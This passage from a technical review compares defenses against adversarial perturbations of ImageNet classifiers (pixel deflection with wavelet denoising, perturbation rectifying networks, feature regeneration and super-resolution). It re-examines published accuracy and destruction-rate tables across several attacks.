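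Replacing a pixel with one of its neighbors changes almost nothing in a patch of clear sky, where nearby pixels are nearly the same color. At the edge of a wing, it may put a blue speck on white metal. The perturbation remains on the other 99.9% of the pixels, so deflection can work only if changing so few pixels disrupts the attack.

### Sparing the object

Prakash and colleagues wanted most of the specks to land on the background, where they would do less harm to the classifier's view of the object. To find the object they used a class activation map, a technique from *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015). The map for class c is

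M_c(x, y) = Σₖ wₖᶜ fₖ(x, y)

Here fₖ(x, y) is the value of the k-th feature map of the last convolution layer at position (x, y), and wₖᶜ is the weight of that feature map for class c. Suppose there are only two feature maps, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2 for "airplane". A position on the wing, where the maps have values of 4 and 1, scores 1.8. A position in the sky, where they have values of 0.5 and 2, scores −0.15.

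In the original technique, the network averages each feature map over the whole image before applying the weights. Training with this average encourages the network to respond to every part of the object, so the map tends to cover all of it. Prakash and colleagues describe taking the maximum instead, which can be high even if the network responds strongly at only one point.

An attack creates a problem for this method, because the class with the highest probability is probably wrong and its map may highlight the wrong place. In one example from the paper's *Supplementary* file, the network labels an attacked picture of a warplane "flatworm" with 99% confidence. The correct class usually remains among the top few, however. In about 38% of cases the attack had simply promoted the class that ranked second on the clean image, often a close relative such as the other species of elephant. Prakash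 and colleagues therefore average the maps of the five most likely classes:

M̂(x, y) = Σᵢ M_cᵢ(x, y) / 2ⁱ,  for i = 1 to 5

The top class has a weight of 1/2, the next 1/4, and so on down to 1/32. They divide the resulting map by its largest value, so that it peaks at 1, and call it a robust activation map.

After picking a pixel, the program looks up the pixel's value v in the map and draws a random number between 0 and 1. It replaces the pixel only if the random number is larger than v, which happens with probability 1 − v. A pixel on the object with a value of 0.9 has a one in ten chance of being replaced, while a background pixel with a value of 0.1 has a nine in ten chance. The printed procedure repeats these steps K times whether or not it replaces the pixel, so setting K to 100 would change fewer than 100 pixels.

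An earlier defense cropped the picture around the object. Prakash and colleagues objected that cropping requires knowing where the object is and removes useful context, such as the sky around an airplane. They also pointed out that an attacker could confine the perturbation to the object. Their own method has a milder form of this last weakness, since it rarely changes the pixels where the map is brightest.

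### Wavelet denoising

Deflection adds noise and leaves most of the perturbation in place. To reduce both, Prakash and colleagues convert the image to YCbCr, a format with one channel for brightness and two for color, and apply a wavelet filter.

A wavelet transform rewrites a picture as a coarse version of itself plus details at several scales. They used the simplest wavelet, known as db1 or Haar, which works on blocks of two by two pixels. For a block with a and b in the top row and c and d below, it computes four coefficients:

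| Coefficient | Formula |
|---|---|
| Scaled average | (a + b + c + d)/2 |
| Left minus right | (a − b + c − d)/2 |
| Top minus bottom | (a + b − c − d)/2 |
| Diagonal difference | (a − b − c + d)/2 |

The transform then repeats the process on the averages, which form a smaller picture. All the difference coefficients of one type at one scale make up a subband. The transform loses no information, so running it backwards restores the picture exactly unless the filter has changed the coefficients.

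As scikit-image's *Wavelet denoising*, a guide to the software library that the published code uses, explains, random noise tends to produce small coefficients. Edges and texture produce the large ones. A filter can therefore reduce noise by suppressing every coefficient below some threshold T. Hard thresholding sets the small coefficients to zero and keeps the others as they are. Soft thresholding also moves the others toward zero by T:

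soft(c) = sign(c) · max(0, |c| − T)

Prakash and colleagues chose soft thresholding with a rule called BayesShrink, which Chang, Yu and Vetterli (2000), in *Adaptive Wavelet Thresholding for Image Denoising and Compression*, devised for ordinary image noise. It sets a separate threshold for each subband:

T = σ² / σₓ

The defender sets σ, the assumed standard deviation of the noise. The other quantity, σₓ, is the standard deviation that the subband's coefficients would have without noise. Chang and colleagues estimate it by subtracting σ² from the average squared coefficient in the subband and taking the square root.

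Suppose σ is 0.04, the value in the main experiments, and the average squared coefficient is 0.008. Subtracting σ² = 0.0016 leaves 0.0064. The square root of that is σₓ = 0.08, so the threshold is 0.0016/0.08 = 0.02. Soft thresholding changes a coefficient of 0.05 to 0.03 and one of −0.01 to 0. Hard thresholding would have left the 0.05 unchanged.

For example, a speck of 0.60 might share a block with three pixels of 0.50. The block's three difference coefficients are −0.05, −0.05 and 0.05, and a threshold of 0.02 shrinks them to −0.03, −0.03 and 0.03. Running the transform backwards gives three pixels of 0.51 and one of 0.57, so the speck now differs from its neighbors by 0.06 instead of 0.10.

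The threshold adapts to the image. A textured subband with a σₓ of 0.16 has a threshold of 0.01, which preserves the texture, while a smooth one with a σₓ of 0.02 has a threshold of 0.08. If the average squared coefficient is no larger than σ², the filter sets the whole subband to zero.

Chang and colleagues calculated that, for random Gaussian noise and typical image statistics, this threshold comes within 5% of the lowest expected squared error that soft thresholding can achieve. An adversarial perturbation is not random noise, though, and Liao and colleagues' denoisers had already shown that a smaller pixel error need not produce a better label. The case for BayesShrink as a defense therefore depends on measurement. Prakash and colleagues compared four thresholding methods after deflection, with these accuracies in percent:

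| Thresholding | Clean | FGSM | Iterative FGSM | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 39.5 | 35.9 | 42.5 | 37.2 | 36.8 |
| VisuShrink | 96.1 | 63.8 | 67.8 | 78.4 | 93.4 |
| SUREShrink | 92.1 | 79.7 | 81.1 | 87.7 | 92.8 |
| BayesShrink | 98.9 | 81.5 | 83.7 | 90.3 | 98.0 |

VisuShrink uses one threshold for the whole image, σ√(2 ln N), where N is the number of pixels. For 89,401 pixels and a σ of 0.04, the threshold is about 0.19, nearly ten times the one in the example above, so VisuShrink blurs the image more. SUREShrink searches for the threshold with the lowest estimated error.

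The figures for hard thresholding don't seem to be a valid comparison of methods. At the same threshold, hard thresholding changes each coefficient by no more than soft thresholding does, so it could hardly have reduced accuracy on clean images to 39.5%. The test presumably used a much larger threshold for hard thresholding.

### Accuracy against six attacks

For the main test, Prakash and colleagues drew 1,000 random images from the ImageNet validation set and classified them with ResNet-50, which labeled 76% correctly. They kept only those roughly 760 images, so accuracy before any attack was 100%. They tuned the three settings on 300 other images and used the same values (σ = 0.04, a window of 10 and 100 deflections) against every attack.

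Two of the six attacks have not appeared earlier in this report. L-BFGS, which Szegedy and co-workers used in 2013, searches for a perturbation with a small ℓ2 norm that produces a chosen label. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) finds the pixels that most influence the output and changes only those.

Because deflection is random, the same image can receive different labels on different runs. The table gives accuracy in percent for a single run and for a majority vote over ten runs. Perturbation sizes are normalized ℓ2 norms. If they are normalized by the norm of the image, as Guo and colleagues do, 0.04 means 4% of the image's norm.

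| Attack | No defense | One run | Vote of ten | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 98.3 | 98.9 | 0 |
| FGSM | 20.0 | 79.9 | 81.5 | 0.05 |
| FGSM, larger | 11.1 | 61.5 | 70.4 | 0.12 |
| Iterative FGSM | 14.1 | 83.7 | 83.7 | 0.03 |
| Iterative FGSM, larger | 11.1 | 62.5 | 72.5 | 0.09 |
| DeepFool | 26.3 | 86.3 | 90.3 | 0.02 |
| DeepFool, larger | 8.0 | 82.4 | 88.9 | 0.08 |
| JSMA | 25.5 | 91.5 | 97.0 | 0.02 |
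| JSMA, larger | 22.1 | 88.9 | 92.1 | 0.05 |
| L-BFGS | 12.1 | 88.0 | 91.6 | 0.02 |
| L-BFGS, larger | 12.1 | 77.0 | 89.0 | 0.04 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 4.8 | 92.7 | 98.0 | 0.04 |

The defense caused the classifier to mislabel only 1.1% of the clean images and restored the correct classification for most of the attacked ones. It did best against the Carlini-Wagner attack, where accuracy rose from 4.8% to 98.0%, and worst against the two versions of FGSM. Voting helped most against the larger perturbations, raising accuracy by 12 points for L-BFGS, but it requires running the classifier ten times for each image.

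The results were similar on a random sample of 10,000 images and on two other classifiers. With voting, accuracy under FGSM was 81.3% for VGG-19 and 87.1% for Inception-v3. Under Carlini-Wagner it was 97.6% and 98.5%.

Some of the attacks were weaker than they should have been. DeepFool normally continues until the label changes. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) ran it on Inception-v3 and ResNet-v2-101 in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, and neither model classified any of the attacked images correctly. In the tests by Prakash and colleagues, ResNet-50 with no defense still classified 26.3% of the attacked images correctly. Those images count toward accuracy after the defense, although the attack had not fooled the model on them.

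### Destruction rates and rival defenses

The destruction rate leaves such images out. Kurakin and colleagues introduced it to study how printing and photographing adversarial images affects them. It is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly again after a transformation, among those it labels correctly when clean and incorrectly after the attack. If an attack fools the classifier on 80 of 100 images and a defense restores the correct labels of 60 of them, the destruction rate is 60/80 = 0.75. Accuracy after the defense would be 80% if the 20 images on which the attack failed kept their correct labels.

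Prakash and colleagues used destruction rates to compare their method with three rivals:

| Defense | FGSM | Iterative FGSM | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing, best combination | 0.434 | 0.644 | 0.786 | 0.915 |
| Random resizing and padding | 0.478 | – | 0.983 | 0.969 |
| Cropping, total variation minimization and quilting | 0.629 | 0.882 | 0.883 | 0.859 |
| Pixel deflection, full version | 0.769 | 0.927 | 0.948 | 0.981 |

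Feature squeezing reduces the number of color levels and smooths the image. Random resizing and padding is the contest entry by Xie and colleagues described earlier. The third competing defense, from Guo and colleagues, includes total variation minimization and quilting. Total variation minimization keeps a random selection of pixels and reconstructs the smoothest image that fits them. Quilting rebuilds the image from small patches of clean photographs.

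Pixel deflection leads in three of the table's four columns, and random resizing does better against DeepFool. The comparison is much less reliable than it looks in the table, because many of the figures come from different experiments.

Two of the four destruction rates for pixel deflection itself conflict with the accuracies reported above. If the defense leaves correct labels unchanged, a rise from 14.1% to 83.7% under iterative FGSM implies a destruction rate of (83.7 − 14.1)/(100 − 14.1) = 0.81, not 0.927. For DeepFool, the same calculation gives 0.87, not 0.948. The iterative FGSM figures would be consistent only if the defense mislabeled about 70% of the images on which the attack had failed, but it mislabels only about 1% of clean images. The rates for FGSM and Carlini-Wagner agree with the accuracies.

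The numbers for random resizing and padding match those Xie and colleagues published for Inception-v3. Under the weakest FGSM attack, accuracy rose from 33.2% to 65.1%, which gives a destruction rate of 0.478. Their results for ResNet-v2-101, which is more similar to ResNet-50, give a rate of 0.617. Pixel deflection still scores higher, but by a smaller margin.

Most of the entries for Guo and colleagues' defense equal their published ResNet-50 accuracy divided by 76%, the accuracy of ResNet-50 on clean images. The FGSM entry is 0.629, but their accuracy under FGSM was 66.65%, which gives 0.877. Guo and colleagues report that FGSM failed on 10–20% of images, but allowing for these failures lowers the figure only slightly. On this calculation, their defense did better against FGSM than pixel deflection did.

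But that result came from a network that Guo and colleagues had retrained on transformed images, and the retrained system classified only 72.1% of clean images correctly. Without retraining, total variation minimization and quilting each recovered the correct label for 30–40% of attacked images, roughly half of the achievable 76%. Pixel deflection has a clear advantage when the defender cannot retrain the classifier, but the published figures do not establish which method is better when retraining is possible.

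### Which part does the work

Prakash and colleagues also tested the parts separately, again with accuracy in percent:

| Processing | Clean | FGSM | Iterative FGSM | DeepFool | JSMA | L-BFGS | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 26.3 | 25.5 | 12.1 | 4.8 |
| JPEG compression | 96.1 | 49.1 | 49.1 | 67.8 | 91.6 | 71.8 | 85.5 |
| Wavelet denoising | 98.7 | 40.6 | 31.2 | 61.1 | 89.1 | 67.2 | 95.4 |
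| Deflection | 97.4 | 79.7 | 82.4 | 86.3 | 95.7 | 90.3 | 95.4 |
| Deflection and JPEG | 96.1 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 86.3 | 93.0 | 89.1 | 94.1 |
| Deflection and wavelet denoising | 98.9 | 81.5 | 83.7 | 90.3 | 97.0 | 91.6 | 98.0 |

Deflection contributes most of the defense's effect. Against iterative FGSM, denoising alone reaches 31.2%, deflection alone 82.4%, and the two together 83.7%, which is a gain of about ten images out of 760 over deflection alone. Adding denoising to deflection gains at most 4 points against any attack, but it also repairs some of the damage that deflection does to clean images.

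Prakash and colleagues argue that wavelets suit this task better than JPEG, which compresses every picture with the same fixed tables. Their results support this only when deflection comes first. Without deflection, JPEG compression beat wavelet denoising against five of the six attacks, though it lowered accuracy on clean images by 2.6 points.

The activation map makes a modest difference. Before denoising, it raised the destruction rate from 0.735 to 0.746 for FGSM, from 0.880 to 0.912 for iterative FGSM and from 0.931 to 0.952 for Carlini-Wagner. For DeepFool, the rate fell slightly, from 0.914 to 0.911. A defender could avoid computing a map for every image with little loss of effectiveness.

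The number of replacements affects accuracy in a stranger way. The table shows single-run accuracy with denoising. The row for zero replacements repeats the earlier result for denoising alone.

| Replacements | Share of pixels | Clean | FGSM | Iterative FGSM | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 98.7 | 40.6 | 31.2 | 95.4 |
| 10 | 0.01% | 98.4 | 75.7 | 78.4 | 89.4 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 98.1 | 79.7 | 81.7 | 93.1 |
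| 1,000 | 1.1% | 94.7 | 71.7 | 75.2 | 86.8 |
| 10,000 | 11% | 80.3 | 69.1 | 71.2 | 69.7 |

Going from 100 replacements to 1,000 damages too many clean images, as one would expect. The effect of the first ten is harder to understand, since they replace only about one pixel in 9,000 yet raise accuracy under iterative FGSM by 47 points.

Even if all ten pixels changed by a quarter of the full range in every color, the ℓ2 norm of the change would be about 1.4 on the 0–1 scale, while a perturbation of 3% of a typical image's norm would be about 8. Attacked images that such a small random change can repair must lie very close to the decision boundary. Wavelet denoising alters far more of the image, so it should repair them too, but it restored fewer than a third. The general argument that classifiers tolerate natural noise does not explain the difference.

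The replacement value also affects accuracy. Averaged over the six attacks, copying a random neighbor gave an accuracy of 87.5%, while using the mean of the window gave 72.3%, the minimum 64.4% and the maximum 63.8%. Denoising alone averaged 64.1% over the same attacks, so using the minimum or maximum was about as accurate as replacing no pixels. Choosing the neighbor from a Gaussian distribution around the pixel, which favors close neighbors, gave 81.4%. Window size mattered less. Extending the window from 10 to 100 pixels lowered accuracy by 2 to 4 points for each attack.

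項, 張 and 櫻井 also report in a 2025 conference abstract, *微細粒度な画像防御の探究* ("Exploring fine-grained image defense"), that the effect depends on the number of deflections and the size of the neighborhood. They found that pixel deflection only partially stopped attacks and worked better on highly textured images than on simple ones. That would make sense if replacements matter only where neighboring pixels differ.

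### Near the boundary, or just fragile?

The Carlini-Wagner attack was the easiest to undo, although it looks stronger than FGSM when there is no defense. One possible reason is that with κ = 0 it stops right beside the decision boundary, while FGSM may carry the image well past it.

Some feature squeezing results fit this explanation. Rounding each color value to 5 bits, or 32 levels, had a destruction rate of 0.957 against Carlini-Wagner but only 0.057 against FGSM. The correct class also often remains among the top five after an attack, which fits the explanation because a small change may be enough to return it to first place.

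Other results don't fit this explanation. Prakash and colleagues say their iterative FGSM stops once it finds an adversarial image, so it too should end near the boundary. Yet wavelet denoising restored far fewer of its images than of DeepFool's or Carlini-Wagner's, and 5-bit rounding had a destruction rate of only 0.022. Perturbation size also makes less difference than one would expect. Making DeepFool's perturbations four times as large lowered accuracy after the full defense only from 90.3% to 88.9%.

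Guo and colleagues also enlarged each Carlini-Wagner perturbation by a constant factor to push the image farther past the decision boundary. Cropping, total variation minimization and quilting still recovered between 30% and 60% of labels on an unchanged network.

Xie and colleagues argue instead that an iterative attack fits its perturbation too closely to the specific network and image, so a small shift or change of scale disrupts it. A single-step attack is cruder but survives such changes better.

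The photographs that Kurakin and colleagues took support this. They printed adversarial images with a budget of 16 on the 0–255 scale, photographed the prints with a phone, and measured the destruction rate. They did this for randomly chosen images, and again for images on which the attack had succeeded and the network was at least 80% confident in its prediction:

| Attack | Random images | Confidently misclassified images |
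|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| Iterative FGSM | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Iterative attack toward the least likely class | 72.2% | 87.5% |

Confident mistakes were harder to undo for FGSM, as expected if only distance from the boundary mattered, but easier to undo for both iterative attacks. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the iterative attacks reach high confidence through fine adjustments that are lost when the image is photographed. Each sample contained only about a hundred images, but the pattern held at all four budgets they tried.

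Fragility therefore probably explains more of pixel deflection's success than nearness to the boundary does, at least for DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. Iterative FGSM is puzzling under either explanation, because replacing a handful of pixels repaired most of its images, while JPEG compression and wavelet denoising repaired very few. The norm may play a part, since both versions of FGSM work under an ℓ∞ budget and spread their changes over every pixel, whereas JSMA concentrates its changes on a few.

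### The attacks left out

Prakash and colleagues did not test PGD. They wrote that PGD and a single-pixel attack had proved robust on small images but did not scale well to large ones, and that their method was meant for large photographs in which many pixels lie outside the object.

For PGD this is a weak reason. Under an ℓ∞ budget, PGD takes the same steps as iterative FGSM, which they did run on large images. Restarting from many random points multiplies the computation, but a defender can learn a good deal from one start. More importantly, PGD usually keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, which gives a defense more to undo than an attack that stops at the first wrong label.

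Prakash and colleagues also computed all six attacks against the bare classifier, without accounting for the defense. Their comparison with rival defenses left out the tests in which Xie and colleagues' attacker knew about the random resizing. When that attacker optimized Carlini-Wagner perturbations over 21 sizes and positions at once, accuracy on Inception-v3 was 62.9%, compared with 96.9% when the attacker was unaware of the resizing. Prakash and colleagues expected their own method to resist informed attackers because pixel replacement is not differentiable, but Athalye and Carlini soon showed that it did not.

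## How the two compare against attacks that ignore them

The original experiments cannot show which defense is better, because Akhtar and colleagues tested the PRN only on universal perturbations and Prakash and colleagues tested PD only on perturbations computed separately for each image. Later researchers used one or both as baselines for new defenses or attacks. Nearly all of their attacks target the classifier without accounting for the defense.

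Borkar and colleagues made the fullest comparison in 2020, when they tested both defenses against universal perturbations to show the advantage of a third defense, which they had developed.

### Repairing features instead of pixels

Their defense works inside the classifier. They prove that a perturbation can change a convolution filter's output by at most the perturbation's norm times the sum of the absolute values of the filter's weights, and they rank filters by this sum. In a trial on 1,000 images, removing the perturbation's effect from the top-ranked half of CaffeNet's first-layer filters raised accuracy from 10% to 56%, close to the 58% for clean images. A real defender has no clean copy of the image, so the defense uses small trained "feature regeneration units" to repair the outputs of the top-ranked half of the filters in up to six layers. The classifier's weights stay frozen.

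For the tests, Borkar and colleagues used the algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues to compute five new universal perturbations per network. Each had a fooling ratio of at least 80% on the 10,000 training images used to compute it. They evaluated the defenses on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and reported restoration accuracy as a fraction, so 0.936 means 93.6%.

### Reading restoration accuracy

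CaffeNet with no defense scores 0.596, which sounds as if it withstands more than half of the attack. It actually labels 56.4% of clean images correctly and only 10.9% of perturbed ones. The score is high because half of the test images are clean:

(0.109 + 0.564) / (2 × 0.564) ≈ 0.597

A classifier that mislabeled every perturbed image would still score 0.5, so the useful part of the scale runs from 0.5 to 1.

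If a defense leaves accuracy on clean images unchanged, its score R can also be used to calculate its accuracy on perturbed images, which is 2R − 1 times the clean accuracy. Feature regeneration scores 0.976 on CaffeNet, which implies 0.952 × 56.4% = 53.7% on perturbed images. The measured figure is 54.2%, so the assumption is nearly right in this case. If a defense lowers accuracy on clean images, the formula underestimates its accuracy on perturbed ones.

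### Five networks and two norms

The table gives restoration accuracy for ℓ∞ perturbations with a budget of 10 and ℓ2 perturbations with a budget of 2,000. The PRN and the feature regeneration units were trained only on ℓ∞ perturbations, and PD needs no training.

| Network | Norm | No defense | PRN | PRN+det | PD | Feature regeneration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | ℓ∞ | 0.596 | 0.936 | 0.952 | 0.873 | 0.976 |
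| VGG-F | ℓ∞ | 0.628 | 0.903 | 0.922 | 0.813 | 0.967 |
| GoogLeNet | ℓ∞ | 0.691 | 0.956 | 0.964 | 0.884 | 0.970 |
| VGG-16 | ℓ∞ | 0.681 | 0.690 | 0.690 | 0.818 | 0.963 |
| ResNet-152 | ℓ∞ | 0.670 | 0.834 | 0.834 | 0.845 | 0.982 |
| CaffeNet | ℓ2 | 0.677 | 0.922 | 0.936 | 0.782 | 0.964 |
| VGG-F | ℓ2 | 0.671 | 0.880 | 0.900 | 0.784 | 0.961 |
| GoogLeNet | ℓ2 | 0.682 | 0.971 | 0.975 | 0.857 | 0.912 |
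| VGG-16 | ℓ2 | 0.697 | 0.834 | 0.835 | 0.809 | 0.876 |
| ResNet-152 | ℓ2 | 0.709 | 0.868 | 0.868 | 0.840 | 0.926 |

The PRN beats PD in eight of the ten rows, as expected, since this attack produced the PRN's training data. PD still does fairly well. On CaffeNet under the ℓ∞ attack, its score implies about 42% accuracy on perturbed images, compared with 49% for the PRN and 11% with no defense.

The two columns may not come from the same experiment, however. For CaffeNet, VGG-F and GoogLeNet, 11 of the 12 figures for PRN and PRN+det equal those that Akhtar and colleagues published, and the twelfth differs by 0.008. Borkar and colleagues therefore seem to have copied them, which would mean that PRN and PD were tested on different images and perturbations for these networks. The effect on the comparison is probably small, because both sets of perturbations came from the same algorithm with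 the same budget and minimum fooling ratio.

The PRN's results on VGG-16 are harder to interpret. It adds about 1 percentage point of accuracy on perturbed images under the ℓ∞ attack, but about 19 under the ℓ2 attack, which it was not trained on. Akhtar and colleagues built PRNs only for the three older networks, and Borkar and colleagues do not explain in their paper or its supplement how they obtained one for VGG-16 or ResNet-152. If they used a PRN trained for another network, the 0.690 would reflect a failure to transfer between networks rather than a failure of the method.

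The scores can also be misleading about other kinds of defense. On ResNet-152, PD scores 0.845, while an adversarially trained network (one trained on adversarial images) scores 0.778. But the adversarially trained network scores between 0.775 and 0.778 against every universal attack in the paper, weak or strong, so the attacks apparently have almost no effect on it. It scores lower than PD because it labels fewer clean images correctly, and half of the test images are clean.

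### Larger budgets

Borkar and colleagues then raised the ℓ∞ budget on CaffeNet without retraining anything. The figures in parentheses are accuracies on perturbed images, calculated from the scores by assuming that the defenses don't affect clean images.

| Budget ξ | No defense | PRN | PD | Feature regeneration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.596 (11%) | 0.936 (49%) | 0.873 (42%) | 0.976 (54%) |
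| 15 | 0.543 (5%) | 0.603 (12%) | 0.616 (13%) | 0.952 (51%) |
| 20 | 0.525 (3%) | 0.555 (6%) | 0.549 (6%) | 0.896 (45%) |
| 25 | 0.519 (2%) | 0.526 (3%) | 0.524 (3%) | 0.854 (40%) |

When the perturbation budget rises from 10 to 15, accuracy on perturbed images falls by about 38 points for the PRN and 29 for PD. These drops do not depend on the assumption about clean images, because any harm to clean images is the same at both budgets and cancels out.

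A budget of 15 is moderate. Kurakin and colleagues used 16 for the images they printed and photographed, and Borkar and colleagues describe the perturbations as visible only at 25. The collapse probably happens because both defenses suit one size of perturbation. The PRN was trained on perturbations with an ℓ∞ norm of 10, and PD's usual noise setting of σ = 0.04 is about 10 levels on the 0–255 scale. A defender could retrain the PRN on larger perturbations or raise σ, losing some accuracy on clean images, but the paper doesn't test this.

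The size of the PRN's drop is less certain than that of PD's, because the PRN's score at 10 appears to come from Akhtar and colleagues and the other scores from a new experiment.

### Universal attacks from other algorithms

An attacker can also switch to a different algorithm. Borkar and colleagues tested six, three on each of two networks. Fast Feature Fool and G-UAP compute a perturbation without training images. NAG and GAP train a network to generate perturbations, Singular Fool derives them from singular vectors, and sPGD applies PGD to batches of images at once.

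| Attack | Network | No defense | PRN | PD | Feature regeneration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Feature Fool | CaffeNet | 0.645 | 0.729 | 0.847 | 0.941 |
| NAG | CaffeNet | 0.670 | 0.660 | 0.767 | 0.840 |
| Singular Fool | CaffeNet | 0.815 | 0.732 | 0.871 | 0.914 |
| GAP | ResNet-152 | 0.640 | 0.774 | 0.784 | 0.922 |
| G-UAP | ResNet-152 | 0.726 | 0.777 | 0.807 | 0.914 |
| sPGD | ResNet-152 | 0.671 | 0.823 | 0.890 | 0.976 |

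Pixel deflection (PD) beats the perturbation rectifying network (PRN) in every comparison on attacks the PRN was not trained against. The reversal is clearest on CaffeNet, where the PRN led by 0.063 on its training attack but trails by more than 0.1 on all three new ones. PD has no training set to overfit, while the PRN learned the local texture of one algorithm's perturbations.

Against NAG and Singular Fool, accuracy is lower with the PRN than with no defense. The difference for NAG is only about 1 percentage point, which the accuracy the PRN normally loses on clean images could explain. For Singular Fool it is about 9 points. Akhtar and colleagues mention a loss of at most 2 points on clean images, so beyond that loss, the PRN would have made CaffeNet mislabel roughly another 7% of the perturbed images. The detector might have prevented some of these errors, but the test did not include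 PRN+det.

Feature regeneration, the defense by Borkar and colleagues, leads in every row. But when they attacked CaffeNet with perturbations computed on VGG-16, it raised accuracy only from 43.1% to 45.7%. It also scored below the PRN on GoogLeNet under the ℓ2 attack.

### Perturbations made with few or no images

The attack listed as G-UAP comes from *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, the paper by Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu with the independent test of the PRN mentioned earlier. Their attack feeds the perturbation δ itself into the network and adjusts it to minimize

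−log Πᵢ ‖lᵢ(δ)‖₂,  subject to ‖δ‖∞ < ξ

where lᵢ(δ) is the output of the i-th convolution layer. Minimizing this makes every layer respond as strongly as possible to the perturbation, so that when an attacker adds δ to a photograph, the false responses drown out the real ones. The attacker needs no photographs and no labels. A stronger version adds random noise with the average and range of real pixel values, and the strongest uses real training images.

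The table gives fooling ratios on GoogLeNet under these three versions and the original universal attack, all at a budget of 10. Lower figures are better for the defender, except in the clean-accuracy column.

| Defense | Clean accuracy | No images | Noise | Real images | Original attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7% | 58.6% | 71.4% | 83.5% | 78.5% |
| PRN | 68.9% | 31.3% | 46.6% | 52.5% | 21.4% |
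| JPEG, quality 75 | 67.5% | 35.7% | 51.2% | 61.4% | 42.6% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 64.2% | 29.3% | 41.8% | 44.6% | 31.4% |
| Bilateral smoothing | 60.3% | 17.1% | 21.5% | 22.3% | 22.7% |
| Gaussian smoothing | 58.1% | 25.8% | 35.6% | 32.7% | 32.8% |
| Quilting | 51.3% | 30.8% | 36.1% | 34.8% | 25.8% |

When the PRN is the defense, the strongest new attack changes more than twice as many labels as the attack the PRN trained on. With bilateral smoothing, a standard filter that blurs an image while preserving sharp edges, all four attacks succeed at about the same rate. Mopuri and colleagues conclude that simple transformations outperform the PRN and that the PRN gives "scarce security" against unfamiliar universal attacks.

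None of the ten transformations tested beat the perturbation rectifying network (PRN) on both fooling ratio and clean accuracy. Five had lower fooling ratios than the PRN on all three new attacks, but they lowered clean accuracy by 6 to 19 points, compared with less than 1 point for the PRN.

If an attack changes correct and incorrect labels at the same rate, accuracy under the strongest attack would be roughly 68.9% × 0.475 = 33% with the PRN and 60.3% × 0.777 = 47% with bilateral smoothing. By this estimate, smoothing would give higher overall accuracy only if more than about 38% of incoming images were perturbed. Few ordinary services face attacks on that scale, though someone defending against a single determined attacker might care only about accuracy on the perturbed images.

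### Pixel deflection against super-resolution

*Image Super-Resolution as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (Mustafa, Khan and colleagues, 2019) provides the most detailed later test of pixel deflection (PD) against perturbations computed separately for each image. The defense it proposes applies the same BayesShrink wavelet denoising as PD, with the same σ of 0.04, and then doubles the image's resolution with a neural network trained to add realistic detail.

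They used 5,000 ImageNet validation images that each classifier labeled correctly, and computed all attacks on the undefended classifier. FGSM had budgets of 2, 5 and 10, and the iterative versions of FGSM a maximum of 16. They call their results destruction rates, but the figures are accuracies, shown here in percent for two of the three classifiers:

| Attack | ResNet-50, PD | ResNet-50, super-resolution | Inception-v3, PD | Inception-v3, super-resolution |
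|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7 | 93.9 | 91.9 | 97.0 |
| FGSM, budget 2 | 84.6 | 86.1 | 71.1 | 94.2 |
| FGSM, budget 5 | 77.0 | 77.2 | 66.7 | 87.9 |
| FGSM, budget 10 | 66.8 | 64.9 | 58.9 | 79.7 |
| Iterative FGSM | 91.2 | 92.3 | 90.9 | 96.2 |
| DeepFool | 90.3 | 91.5 | 88.1 | 96.1 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 91.7 | 93.1 | 90.4 | 96.0 |
| Momentum FGSM | 89.6 | 92.0 | 90.1 | 95.9 |
| Diverse-input FGSM | 57.0 | 60.7 | 57.6 | 67.9 |
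| Diverse-input with momentum | 29.5 | 31.9 | 21.9 | 31.7 |

Super-resolution does much better than pixel deflection on Inception-v3, and the results on the third classifier, Inception-ResNet-v2, are similar. On ResNet-50, the classifier that Prakash and colleagues used most, the two defenses are nearly equal, and pixel deflection is slightly ahead against the largest FGSM perturbations.

Pixel deflection made ResNet-50 mislabel 7.3% of clean images in Mustafa and colleagues' tests, compared with 1.1% to 1.7% in the original experiments by Prakash and colleagues. Most of the difference seems to come from the denoising step or the classifier, because wavelet denoising alone preserved only 92.7% of clean labels in Mustafa and colleagues' tests, compared with 98.7% in the original experiments.

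In the original tests by Prakash and colleagues, denoising alone repaired few images attacked with iterative FGSM. Mustafa and colleagues later tested denoising alone on ResNet-50 and measured 71.2% under iterative FGSM, 71.8% under DeepFool and 79.0% under Carlini-Wagner, but only 12.7% under single-step FGSM with a budget of 5. Iterative FGSM behaved like the other iterative attacks, which supports the view that their perturbations are finely tuned and easy to disrupt. The earlier result may have depended on how Prakash and colleagues implemented the attack.

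Attackers can make an iterative perturbation less fragile without knowing which defense is in use. Diverse-input FGSM randomly resizes and pads the image before each gradient step, so that the perturbation works on many variants of the image. It cut ResNet-50's accuracy with PD from about 91% to 57%, and adding momentum, which smooths the direction of successive steps, cut it to 29.5%. Random resizing and padding did much worse as a defense, at 6.6% and 4.2% respectively, because the attack uses the same transformation. PD held up better than most rival defenses, but it still failed on most images against the momentum version, which was not designed to defeat it.

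A much simpler defense did about as well as pixel deflection (PD) against three attacks. On a separate set of 1,000 images, Mustafa and colleagues doubled each image's width and height by repeating its pixels. Inception-v3's accuracy was then 86.4% under iterative FGSM, 87.3% under DeepFool and 82.5% under Carlini-Wagner, compared with 86.2%, 84.2% and 84.9% with PD. Repeating pixels lowered accuracy on clean images by 1 point, compared with 9 for PD. PD had a large advantage only against diverse-input FGSM, with 54.6% accuracy compared with 36.0% for repeating pixels.

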